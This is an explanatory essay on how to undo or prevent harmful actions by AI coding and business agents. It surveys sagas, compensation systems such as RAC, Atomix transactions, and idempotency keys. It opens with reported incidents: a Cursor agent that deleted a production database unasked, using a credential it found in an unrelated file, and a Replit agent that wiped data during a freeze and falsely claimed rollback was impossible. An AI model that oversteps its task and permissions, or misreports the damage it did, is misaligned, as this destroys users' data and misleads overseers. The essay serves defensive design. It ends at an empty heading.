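On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Railway hosted the database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway followed a few days later with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on what the agent did but differ on the credential and the backups.

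### Nine seconds at PocketOS

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from the production system that customers use. It found a credential that didn't match and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting storage. The agent sent a single request containing the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation, deleting the production database in nine seconds, according to Crane.

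When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, since the ID didn't show what the volume contained. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such a "confession" from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

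The agent also said it had broken its safety rules. The rule it quoted bans destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, so it didn't cover a request to Railway's API. A written rule may not cover every case, and a model can ignore a rule even when it applies.

The backups on the volume disappeared too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Crane hadn't known this. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

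### How the data came back

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that Crane announced on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back.

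He also explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. This left PocketOS without access to any recent copy, but Railway still had a copy it could restore. He doesn't specify which one it used.

Other customers could not count on a recovery like this. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for any copy of a volume from before the evening of 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

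docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* describes how another Railway customer lost production data in May to a command run inside the database. The customer asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply was that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, whereas this volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. An agent with access to a database can run the same command, so protecting the volume leaves a large gap.

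### What would have prevented the loss

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway customers could limit a token's access. Crane says they couldn't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that project tokens could be restricted to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

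Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments but right about operations, because none of these tokens was limited to a task such as changing domains. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if PocketOS needed the token to change production domains, restricting it to production would still have let the agent delete the production database.

The table shows what each of four changes would probably have done on its own:

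| Change | Effect on the deletion | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token that can only change domains | Railway refuses the request | None |
| Approval by a person | Stopped if the person recognises the volume | None, or everything |
| 48-hour delay before deletion is final | Database goes offline but is recoverable | A short outage |
| Daily backups stored elsewhere | Goes ahead | Up to a day of data, plus an outage |

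The narrower token, which follows the principle of least privilege, is the best single fix because it works whatever the agent decides. But an agent that searches files may still find another credential.

Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete alone. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion through a separate channel, such as a text message. The separate channel is safer because an agent could type the name. The message would also have to include the words "production database", because a person shown only an ID might approve the request without realizing what it would delete.

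The delay would not have stopped the agent, but Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and would have had two days to reverse it. Railway's dashboard already had this delay, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions now have it too. Abdelwahab says the company also delays deleting the backups. This is a substantial improvement, although it doesn't help if nobody notices the loss within two days.

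Storing backups elsewhere would only have limited the loss, because even a good backup lacks any data entered after it was made. Improving the agent's judgement would help too, but PocketOS was already using what Crane calls the industry's most capable model, with explicit safety rules.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to projects the user selects. He claims this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but an agent can still misuse a permitted tool. The server's limits also don't apply to an agent that finds a powerful token on disk and calls the API directly, as the agent in this incident did.

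### Replit and a Swedish television series

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds and hosts apps. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed months of work and that rollback was impossible. Rollback was possible, and if he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data he could still recover. An agent's report on its own damage needs checking as much as any other claim it makes. Even the hosting company's dashboard was misleading in the PocketOS case, so asking the provider directly is worthwhile before rebuilding anything by hand.

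The broadcaster TV4 investigated the reported deletion of the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*'s second season and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had reported in October 2026 that an AI agent deleted the edit, and *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) repeated the story. On current evidence, the incident shouldn't be counted as an agent failure.

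The TV4 case is still a useful example of a failed recovery. TV4 said its backup had failed, which left only the raw footage. Editors can re-edit the series from that footage, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027. A company can find out whether its backups work by regularly restoring one as a test.

### The cost of restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment. Railway's snapshots are "copy-on-write", so each one initially shares its data with the live volume. When something changes, the system keeps the old version for the snapshot and stores the new one separately. Snapshots are therefore quick to make and need little extra storage at first, but they can easily end up in the same place as the data they protect.

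Suppose the travel company takes a snapshot at 02:00 every day. At 14:00 an agent deletes 500 customer records by mistake. Since 02:00, staff and other agents have entered 20 bookings an hour, and all 240 are still in the database. Restoring the snapshot brings back the 500 records but discards the 240 bookings, along with every payment, cancellation and corrected address from those twelve hours. If nobody notices the deletion until 17:00, restoring the snapshot discards 300 bookings.

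If snapshots are *h* hours apart, a mistake can happen at any time, and people take *d* hours to notice it, restoring the last good snapshot discards an average of

*h*/2 + *d*

hours of work. With daily snapshots and a three-hour delay, that is 15 hours. Hourly snapshots reduce it to 3.5 hours, most of which comes from the delay in noticing. An hour also costs more as agents work faster, because more changes accumulate in it.

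This trade-off arises when an agent damages only part of a database. At PocketOS the whole volume was deleted, so restoring an old copy did not discard any surviving bookings. But rental firms then used the three-month-old copy over the weekend, and the original that Railway recovered on Monday would have lacked anything they entered. Abdelwahab doesn't explain how PocketOS combined the two copies.

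Mistakes that go unnoticed for longer are even harder to undo. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, according to its *Backups*. If an agent has been entering wrong prices for ten days, every available daily backup contains some of them. The newest backup without errors may be a weekly one from several days before the first wrong price.

Railway makes the restoration reversible. It puts the restored data on a new volume, disconnects the old one without deleting it, and lets the customer review the change before it takes effect. If the snapshot was a poor choice, the customer still has the damaged but more recent data.

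### Products that rewind a database

Hosting companies increasingly market recovery features as protection against agents. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) argues that the danger is growing because agents are improving and gaining access to more critical systems. The company sells data storage and has an interest in saying so, but the argument fits the PocketOS case, where a capable model did the damage because it could reach the production system.

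Some of these features are ordinary snapshots. In September, Replit (2026) introduced scheduled backups, which make one full restore point of a production database each day if the customer turns them on. A customer who relies on these alone could still lose almost a day of work.

Railway now offers a more precise method, which it describes in *Point-in-Time Recovery*. The database writes every change to a log, which Railway continuously copies to separate storage. Railway also regularly backs up the whole database. To return to 13:59, Railway loads the last backup from before then and replays the logged changes up to 13:59. In the formula above, this reduces *h* almost to zero but leaves *d* unchanged.

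Railway says customers can roll a Postgres database back about four weeks. For a MySQL database, the limit is seven days and the restore point must be a whole second. The restored copy contains nothing from within that second, so a payment made just before the agent's mistake, in the same second, would be missing.

The feature can't recover anything from before its first backup, so it has to be on before the mistake. The restored database's settings also expose a credential that can both read and write to the original's archive. An agent that gets these settings to inspect the damage could therefore destroy the backups needed to repair it. A token for the whole account, like the one at PocketOS, could probably be used to access the archive too.

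For this reason, customers also need a copy outside the account. Railway recommends combining snapshots and point-in-time recovery with exports that customers make themselves and can store with another provider. Exports are also the easiest of the three to test.

### Restoring only what the agent changed

Railway's and Replit's products rewind a whole database, which also undoes the work of people and agents who did nothing wrong. Selective restoration avoids this by putting back only the damaged records. Railway's point-in-time recovery makes this possible because it creates the restored database next to the original, which keeps running. The travel company could open the 13:59 copy, find the 500 deleted customers and add them to the live database without changing the 300 new bookings.

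Deciding what to copy requires three versions of each record: the one from before the agent's change, the one the agent left, and the current one. If the current version is still the one the agent left, nobody has edited that record since, and the old version is usually safe to restore. Otherwise there is a conflict. These invented examples show the main possibilities:

| Record | Before the agent | After the agent | Three hours later | Sensible repair |
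|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room price | $280 | $28 | $28 | Restore $280 |
| Room price | $280 | $28 | $295 | Keep $295 if a person set it deliberately |
| Booking | Present | Deleted | Deleted | Restore it if the room is still free |
| Booking | Present | Deleted | Re-entered under a new number | Keep the new one to avoid a duplicate |

The deleted booking is hard to restore safely, even though nobody has changed the record since. Another agent may have seen an empty room and sold it to someone else, in which case restoring the record would create a double booking. Comparing records one at a time won't reveal this conflict, so the company also needs rules that apply across records, such as one booking per room per night.

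Rollback also requires knowing which changes the agent made. If every agent uses the same database credential, the log records what changed and when, but may not record which agent was responsible. Separate credentials make it much easier to select one agent's changes. Even then, other agents may have used its wrong figures. If a second agent calculated a discount from the $28 price, restoring $280 leaves the wrong discount in place, recorded under the second agent's name even though that agent made no mistake of its own.

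Restoring the company's database doesn't change records held by other companies. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, customers who had joined since it was made no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. Recovering the accounts resolves most of it, but if the travel company has charged someone $28 for a $280 room, it has to correct the charge separately.

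## Compensating for actions already taken

Actions recorded by other companies, such as hotel bookings and card charges, each need their own compensation. A saga organises the compensations for a whole job. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed the idea for database transactions that would otherwise hold locks for hours.

They split the long job into steps *T*1, *T*2, …, *Tn*, each a transaction that commits at once. The programmer also writes a compensation for each step, *C*1, *C*2 and so on. The system then guarantees that either every step completes or, if the job stops after step *j*, it runs

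*T*1, *T*2, …, *Tj*, *Cj*, …, *C*2, *C*1

If step four fails, the database first rolls back whatever that step had done. The system then compensates for steps three, two and one in that order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

A compensation doesn't have to restore the old state. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations and a saga adds one. Other customers then reserve five seats, making 86, before the saga fails. Restoring the count to 80 would erase their reservations, so the compensation subtracts one and leaves 85.

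Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the system saves its state between steps and resumes from the last saved state after a crash. This suits jobs like paying interest on thousands of accounts, where every step will eventually succeed if retried enough times.

### Workflows written by a language model

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. A language model first proposes itineraries and revises them until the user chooses one. The system then turns the choice into five bookings (two flights, two hotels and a train), each with a matching cancellation. It also keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which. If a booking fails, the system uses the graph to determine what to cancel, and the model replans only the affected part of the trip.

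Separate agents check the plans because a model can lose track of its own constraints. In one test, Claude 3.7 had to reschedule a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight was delayed by three hours. Its new schedule left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30, all against explicit instructions. Chang and Geng responded by saving the constraints outside the conversation and giving each of two checking agents only a small part of the problem. This is a sensible remedy for forgetting, but compensation in this test only meant cancelling entries in a schedule, with no outside party, such as a hotel, that could refuse a cancellation or charge for it.

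### A log outside the model

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the workflow's code, choose the compensating tools and work out their inputs. Their own system, presented in May 2026, can be added to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. It works as follows:

1. Before each tool call, RAC writes the tool and its inputs to a permanent log and marks the call as pending. Afterwards it records the result and marks the call as completed or failed.
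2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC tries again, waiting between attempts.
3. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If there is no alternative, RAC works backwards through the log. For each call it looks up the compensating tool, takes the inputs it needs (such as a booking reference) from the log, and runs it.
5. RAC adds a summary of the failure and the compensations to the agent's prompt. The agent then decides what to do next.

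A developer can pair tools with their compensating tools when setting up the agent, or a tool's supplier can name the compensating tool in the tool's MCP description. Otherwise RAC asks a language model to find one, but the model never keeps the log or decides the order of the compensations.

RAC assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error each time would block harmless tools, such as one that prints text. RAC also compensates for every completed step, even when undoing only one would be enough.

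### The trip worked through to failure

Suppose the travel company pays for a customer's flight and hotel, emails a confirmation and then charges the customer $500, but the bank declines the card. With invented prices and fees, the log and the compensations look like this:

| Step | Log entry | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight booked, reference F17, $220 | Cancel F17 | Nothing, because the airline refunds it in full |
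| 2 | Hotel booked, reference H42, $280 | Cancel H42 | A $40 cancellation fee |
| 3 | Confirmation emailed | Email a correction | A customer who may have read and acted on the first email |
| 4 | Charge of $500 declined | None | Nothing |

RAC would first look for an alternative to the failed payment, and a model might suggest charging another card on file. The payment system should refuse the charge unless the customer has agreed to it. RAC would then send the correction, then cancel the hotel and then the flight, and the company would recover $460 of its $500.

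The email is the hardest step to put right. If the customer bought a concert ticket after reading the confirmation, a correction won't get that money back. When the steps are undone in reverse order, the correction also goes out before anyone knows whether the cancellations will succeed. The company can truthfully write that the payment failed and that it is cancelling the trip, but not that the trip is already cancelled.

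The company also has to set up the correction in advance. Otherwise RAC might find no compensating tool and treat the email as harmless, leaving the customer with a confirmation for a trip that no longer exists. Sending the email only after the payment had gone through would have avoided the need for a correction.

### What the experiments found

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent given instructions and examples on recovering from failures, and SagaLLM. They mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran each problem three times. The benchmarks were τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and REALM-Bench, which covers planning and scheduling. The prompts in both describe the failures that can occur, so the researchers added three problems with failures that the prompts don't describe. The table shows the success rates on τ²-bench and the number of successful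 runs on the added problems.

| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail service | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecoms service | 45% | – | 100% | 99% |
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Group booking, third flight always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

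In the customer service tests, an agent could also succeed by declining a task and leaving nothing half-done. SagaLLM actually completed only 2% of the telecoms tasks, compared with 99% for RAC. This probably explains why RAC used more tokens there (176,000) than SagaLLM (100,000).

On the five original REALM-Bench problems, the ordinary agent succeeded every time, so RAC had no failures to prevent. SagaLLM used far more tokens and took much longer than RAC. On one problem it used 250,000 tokens and took almost 11 minutes, while RAC used 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds. RAC's score on another of the five is unclear, because the paper reports it as three out of three in one place and one out of three in another.

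The group booking is the best test of compensation, because the agent has to cancel two completed bookings when the third fails. RAC succeeded in just one more run than SagaLLM. It took less than half the time but used twice as many tokens, and it averaged 15 compensations per run when two would have been enough. The agent probably kept rebooking the flights after each rollback. At $40 per cancellation, 15 would cost $600. None of the four systems succeeded in any run with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

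SagaLLM may also have been at a disadvantage because Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code themselves. The code failed when they ran it, and its developers didn't reply. The results are fairly good evidence that repeated replanning takes a lot of computation, but weak evidence that RAC can reliably undo a long series of actions.

### When a compensation fails

The theory of sagas depends on compensations succeeding. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, argue that a system must finish any compensation it starts, because aborting one makes no sense. But the hotel's system may be down when the cancellation arrives. In RAC's published pseudocode, the first compensation to fail ends the rollback and produces an error report, so if the hotel cancellation failed, RAC would not try to cancel the flight.

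Durable execution makes this less likely. A durable execution system records the result of each step as a program runs, so that after a crash the program can resume without repeating recorded steps. If it crashed after cancelling the hotel, it would resume and cancel the flight, which an ordinary program might never do. Temporal's *Saga Pattern*, a guide to one such system, recommends retrying compensations until they succeed. If one keeps failing, the program should run the others and alert a person.

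Temporal also recommends registering each compensation before taking the step it offsets. If the company's program crashes after sending the hotel booking but before getting a reply, the cancellation is already on its list. The hotel may never have received the booking, and the program may send the cancellation more than once, so the cancellation has to be idempotent and harmless if there is no booking.

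A delayed booking request could arrive after its cancellation. Oxide, which makes servers, requires an undo to stay in effect even if the original action runs again afterwards. The hotel could meet this requirement by recording the cancelled booking's ID and rejecting any later request that uses it.

Retrying doesn't help if the hotel refuses to cancel because the deadline has passed. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing an alternative compensation or having a person fix the problem. For the travel company, the alternative might be to offer the room to another customer. A saga holds no locks while it waits, so a slow manual repair doesn't block other work.

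### A retry that charges twice

A payment that times out is more dangerous than one the bank declines, because the customer may or may not have paid. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied how agents handle this in 25,930 simulated runs with nine recent models. When the payment had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs.

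Even with better checks, an agent can't tell a lost payment request from a delayed one. If the request is delayed by an hour, every check during that hour shows no payment, just as it would if the request were lost. Sending the payment again within the hour is right if the request was lost, but charges the customer twice if it was delayed. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

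An idempotency key prevents a retry from making a duplicate payment if the payment service accepts one. When Li let agents attach keys to every action that changed something, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. When ordinary code attached the keys instead, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once rose to 99%.

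How the code creates the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's ID, the type of action, the content of the request and a block of time. If the agent rewords the payment's description, or if the retry falls in the next block, the key changes and the customer may pay twice. Restate's *Sagas*, a guide to another durable execution system, describes a safer method. The program generates a random key, saves it, registers the refund and only then sends the charge. Every retry uses the saved key, even after a crash.

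RAC retries failed calls automatically, and its published procedure doesn't mention keys. This is risky because automatic retries of this kind reduced the share of fully correct runs in Li's tests from 72% to 50%. RAC would also mark a payment that timed out as failed, even if it had gone through. If the rollback covers only actions marked as completed, as the pseudocode suggests, RAC wouldn't refund that payment.

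Refunding a double charge is a poor substitute for preventing it, because the customer may go overdrawn before the refund arrives. Li reasonably counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. A refund also depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and in 90% of the runs with duplicates the agent reported that it had completed the task.

When a service accepts no key, the safest course may be not to retry an action after a crash. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that instead marks the action as "unknown". The system can request a receipt if the service provides them. Otherwise the action can remain unresolved until someone investigates.

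### When another agent has already acted

Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other agents can see and use its results before the whole job has succeeded. Suppose a car-hire agent sees the Lisbon hotel booking and reserves a car for delivery there. The payment then fails and the company cancels the hotel booking. The car reservation is still valid, but it's useless to the customer.

Durable execution and idempotent actions don't help here. The hotel cancellation ran exactly once and the car-hire agent made no mistake, so there is nothing to resume and no duplicate to block.

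Korth and colleagues call an action "dependent" if it used the cancelled result. Undoing every dependent action could set off a long chain of further cancellations, so they aim to leave these actions in place and restore consistency in some other way. In their example, a customer returns a purchase after the shop has ordered a replacement from its supplier. The shop may want to cancel that order or keep the extra stock. No general rule can decide this, because the answer depends on the shop's policy.

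A system can at least track dependencies. SagaLLM's graph would show that the car depends on the hotel if both bookings belong to the same workflow. RAC keeps a separate log for each agent, so the hotel agent's log wouldn't include a car that another agent reserved. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so people can find everything that followed from a bad record. Few systems are close to this, since only 27 of the 435 works surveyed provide any form of rollback.

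*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts compensation for a step while anything that depends on it exists or is still in progress. The company would have to deal with the car reservation before cancelling the hotel. This avoids leaving the car reservation in place without the hotel booking it depends on, but an agent that is slow to respond could delay the hotel cancellation past the deadline.

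Some effects leave no record connecting them to the action that caused them. While one customer holds the last seat on a flight, another customer's agent may see a full plane and pay $150 more for a later one. Cancelling the first reservation frees the seat but doesn't return the $150, and the second agent's log shows only a search and an ordinary booking. The only reliable protection is to keep others from relying on a step until the whole job is certain to succeed.

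### Who should choose the compensation

The main argument for fixed code is that an agent that has just made a mistake is a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly points out that whatever caused the error can also corrupt the repair. For example, when a user asked the Gemini agent to put back the files it had destroyed, it still treated them as being in a folder that didn't exist. Code that works from a log doesn't rely on the agent's mistaken record of events, and it doesn't miss a booking because the conversation has become too long.

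The argument for using a model is that fixed code can't anticipate every situation. When the customer's card is declined, RAC cancels the whole trip if it finds no alternative payment. A person would probably ask for another card first and keep the hotel until the free cancellation period ended. Unlike a fixed pairing of "book" with "cancel", a model can suggest this and can also write a correction that suits the original email.

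Letting a model pair actions with compensations may be less of a problem than it seems. On the REALM-Bench problems where Perera and colleagues tried both methods, RAC generally did as well when a model chose the compensations as when people specified them. But tool names like "book_flight" and "cancel_flight" make the choice easy. The choice is harder when one tool refunds a payment, another issues store credit, and company policy determines which to use.

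In the code from Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, the model chooses which hotel and flight to book, and each booking tool adds its own cancellation to a list before making the booking. If a step fails permanently, ordinary code runs the cancellations in reverse order. The model can't omit or invent a cancellation, but the code cancels everything, as RAC does.

Zhu and colleagues give the model more freedom by letting it propose each recovery step, such as checking, waiting, retrying or compensating. Fixed checks block any step that could cause harm under the known rules of the service. In 58 paired tests, two models completed 30 tasks with certainty when they received a planning program's advice, compared with 9 when they were told only to look for evidence. In a separate set of 37 cases, four programs with no language model each completed 28, so the model may not be needed where the rules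 are fully known. All these programs had a full list of the ways each service might behave, which a travel company would rarely have.

For the Lisbon trip, it seems best for the developers of the booking tools to define the cancellations and for ordinary code to log and run them. The model can propose ways to save the trip and draft the correction, within a time limit set by the hotel's cancellation deadline. Refunds also need their own permission, because under least privilege an agent allowed to book a hotel shouldn't automatically be able to send money back. In Zhang's system, every call to an outside service has to pass the same checks on what the agent may do, and a compensation is such a call.

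## Holding actions back until they can safely take effect

A compensating action cannot undo an email that a customer has already read, but a system can hold the email back until the rest of the job has succeeded. Atomix does this with software that sits between agents and their tools. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues first described the system in *Atomix* in February 2026.

### Why a tool's reply is a poor stopping point

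Orchestrators usually treat an action as final once the tool replies. As a result, bookings stay in place when a later payment fails, and an agent can book dates that changed while it was drafting its request. In speculation, several agents try different plans at once and the orchestrator keeps the best one, but an agent whose plan is rejected may already have booked a hotel or emailed the customer.

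Putting tasks in the right order doesn't prevent all of this. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) points out that current orchestrators track which task follows which, but not what each task reads and changes. In the paper's main example, agents remove an outdated option from Django, a web framework. One agent changes the central code, then others update the parts that use it. One of these later agents still relies on an attribute that the first agent deleted, even though the first agent had finished before the later one started. Two agents also edit the same test file, and one silently overwrites the other's work.

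Running these tasks in parallel took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but it caused errors. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning agent, which added the missing dependencies. The new plan worked with both models they tried, but it took only about 19% less time than running the tasks one by one.

### Recording, sealing and waiting

Atomix groups actions that should take effect together into a transaction. Each tool has an adapter, a small piece of code that records what the agent reads and what each call may change. These records make up the transaction's footprint.

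When all the calls in a transaction have returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator seals it. Atomix then aborts the transaction on any further attempt to read or change something. Sealing is necessary because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so Atomix can't determine which resources to check for conflicts until the transaction's footprint is complete.

A sealed transaction may still have to wait for older work. Atomix gives each transaction *T* a number *e*(*T*) that fixes its place in the order. Each resource *r*, such as the stock of one product, has a counter *F*(*r*) called its frontier. *T* can commit only when

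*F*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* in its footprint

The orchestrator may raise the frontier *F*(*r*) to *e* only when every transaction numbered below *e* that touches resource *r* has committed or aborted. Once the frontier reaches *e*, therefore, no earlier work on that resource can still arrive.

The last check is for stale reads. Atomix notes the version of each record when an agent reads it. If another transaction has since changed the record, Atomix aborts the waiting transaction and the agent tries again with current data.

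### Selling the last lamp

Suppose a shop has one lamp left. One agent is selling it to Ana and another to Ben, while a third emails a confirmation to each buyer. Both sales agents read that the stock is 1 and spend several seconds drafting an order.

With plain tool calls, both agents record an order and set the stock to 0, and the third agent sends two confirmations. The stock record still looks correct afterwards. Locking the record during each call doesn't help, because the problem arises between the call that reads the stock and the call that writes it.

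Locking the record for the whole sale prevents a double sale, because Ben's agent can't read the stock until Ana's has finished, and then it sees that the lamp is gone. But Ben's agent has to wait while Ana's generates text, and Cursor's agents often failed to release their locks. The lock also doesn't hold back emails, so Ana may get a confirmation before the bank declines her card.

Suppose Atomix handles both sales, Ana's is number 1, Ben's is number 2, and each includes an email. Both agents read version 7 of the stock record, and Atomix holds their changes and emails. Ben's agent finishes first, but the lamp's frontier is still at 1, so his sale waits. When Ana's sale commits, Atomix records her order, saves the new stock as version 8 and sends her email. The orchestrator raises the frontier to 2. Atomix then finds that Ben's agent read an outdated version, and discards his order and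 email. Ben's agent tries again and tells him the lamp has sold out.

| | Plain calls | Lock on each call | Lock on whole sale | Atomix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for the one lamp | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's confirmation | Sent | Sent | Never written | Discarded |
| Delay for Ben's agent | None | Very short | Before it can start | Before it can commit |

If the bank declines Ana's card, Atomix instead discards her order and email. The stock record stays at version 7, so Ben's sale can go ahead.

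Optimistic concurrency control would also have sold the lamp only once, by letting the first sale to finish go through. If the shop had held each email until its sale had gone through, the result would have been just as good, and Ben wouldn't have had to wait for a slower agent. The frontier is more useful where actions have to take effect in a particular order.

### Three ways to treat an action

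Atomix can't hold back every action, because an agent often needs a real answer before it can continue. It therefore treats actions differently depending on whether it can delay them and whether it can undo them:

| Class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffered | Change to the shop's own stock record | Atomix stores the change | Makes the change | Discards it |
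| Compensable | Hotel booking | The hotel makes the booking at once | Keeps it | Cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Irreversible | Email | Atomix stores the email and reports it as queued | Sends it | Discards it |

Atomix solves only part of the problem that sagas have with early results, because the hotel and its other customers can see a compensable booking before the transaction commits. Other agents that work through Atomix have to wait for earlier work on that booking, but an outside car-hire agent can still act on it and be left with a useless reservation if the booking is cancelled.

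An agent also can't use the result of an irreversible action while that action is being held. An agent can't email a hotel a question, wait for the answer and choose a room within the same transaction. The company would have to split the job in two, and the first part would be final before the second began.

Chen (2026), in *Cordon*, takes a similar approach, holding irreversible actions until the system has validated the whole task.

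### Results with faults, conflicts and emails

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with simpler methods in four kinds of test. In the first, GPT-4.1 handled 30 customer-service tasks for a shop while the researchers made 30% of tool calls go wrong. The faults included failures before the action, failures after the action but before the reply, timeouts, duplicates and failed compensations. A task counted as clean only if the agent completed it and left no stray effects.

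In the conflict test, four agents tried to cancel or change the same orders. The email test had 500 transactions that should have aborted without sending anything. The combined test had conflicts, faults and confirmation messages together.

| Method | Clean tasks with faults | Conflicts per run | Wrong emails, of 500 | Clean runs in combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 0 | 65% |
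| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 53% | – | 200 | 25% |
| Compensation alone | 7% | – | 400 | 24% |
| Optimistic control | 7% | 0 | – | 62% |
| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 3% | – | 0 | 63% |
| Lock on the whole workflow | – | 0 | – | 62% |
| Plain tool calls | 0% | 5.0 | 500 | 17% |

Atomix succeeded most clearly with emails. It sent none of the 500 wrong emails and, in a matching test, sent all 500 correct ones. Compensation failed because it acts only after an email has been sent, and replaying from a checkpoint sent messages again.

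The evidence on recovery is weaker. Atomix and checkpoint replay were too close to separate with 30 tasks, and still too close in 114 runs with a 10% fault rate (59% and 54%). Atomix helped most when an action succeeded but the reply was lost. When this was the only fault, at a rate of 10%, Atomix completed 63% of tasks cleanly, compared with 30% for plain calls. When duplicate requests were the only fault, plain calls did slightly better than Atomix (73% and 67%), but the difference could easily be chance.

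In the combined test, three other methods did about as well as Atomix. The main argument for Atomix is therefore that one system handles several problems with less waiting or programming. The researchers built the competing methods themselves instead of testing commercial systems, and they used fault rates far higher than most real services would have.

Atomix itself is fast. It added 7.7 microseconds per step, when a typical tool takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds to respond.

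### When somebody chooses the wrong class

Atomix relies on programmers to describe each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified emails so that Atomix no longer held them, 300 of the 500 wrong emails went out. In a separate set of tests, they introduced one mistake at a time and ran 200 trials of each:

| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Irreversible action in the wrong class | 17 irreversible actions escaped |
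| Footprint too narrow | 66 conflicts |
| No compensation supplied | 35 effects left behind, with an alert |
| Footprint too broad | No errors, but less work can run in parallel |

It is therefore safer to choose the stricter class and the broader footprint when in doubt. Holding an action that could have been reversed only wastes time, but sending an email too early can't be undone. Classification mistakes are also likely, judging by how many of Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels were too mild.

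Resources can be hard to describe because one file or order can have several names. In one test, comparing names as plain text missed 12 of 28 conflicts, while Atomix caught all 28 by converting the names to a standard form. Atomix can only hold calls that go through its adapter, so it couldn't hold a call like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, which an agent made directly to Railway with a token it had found.

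### How often agents interfere with one another

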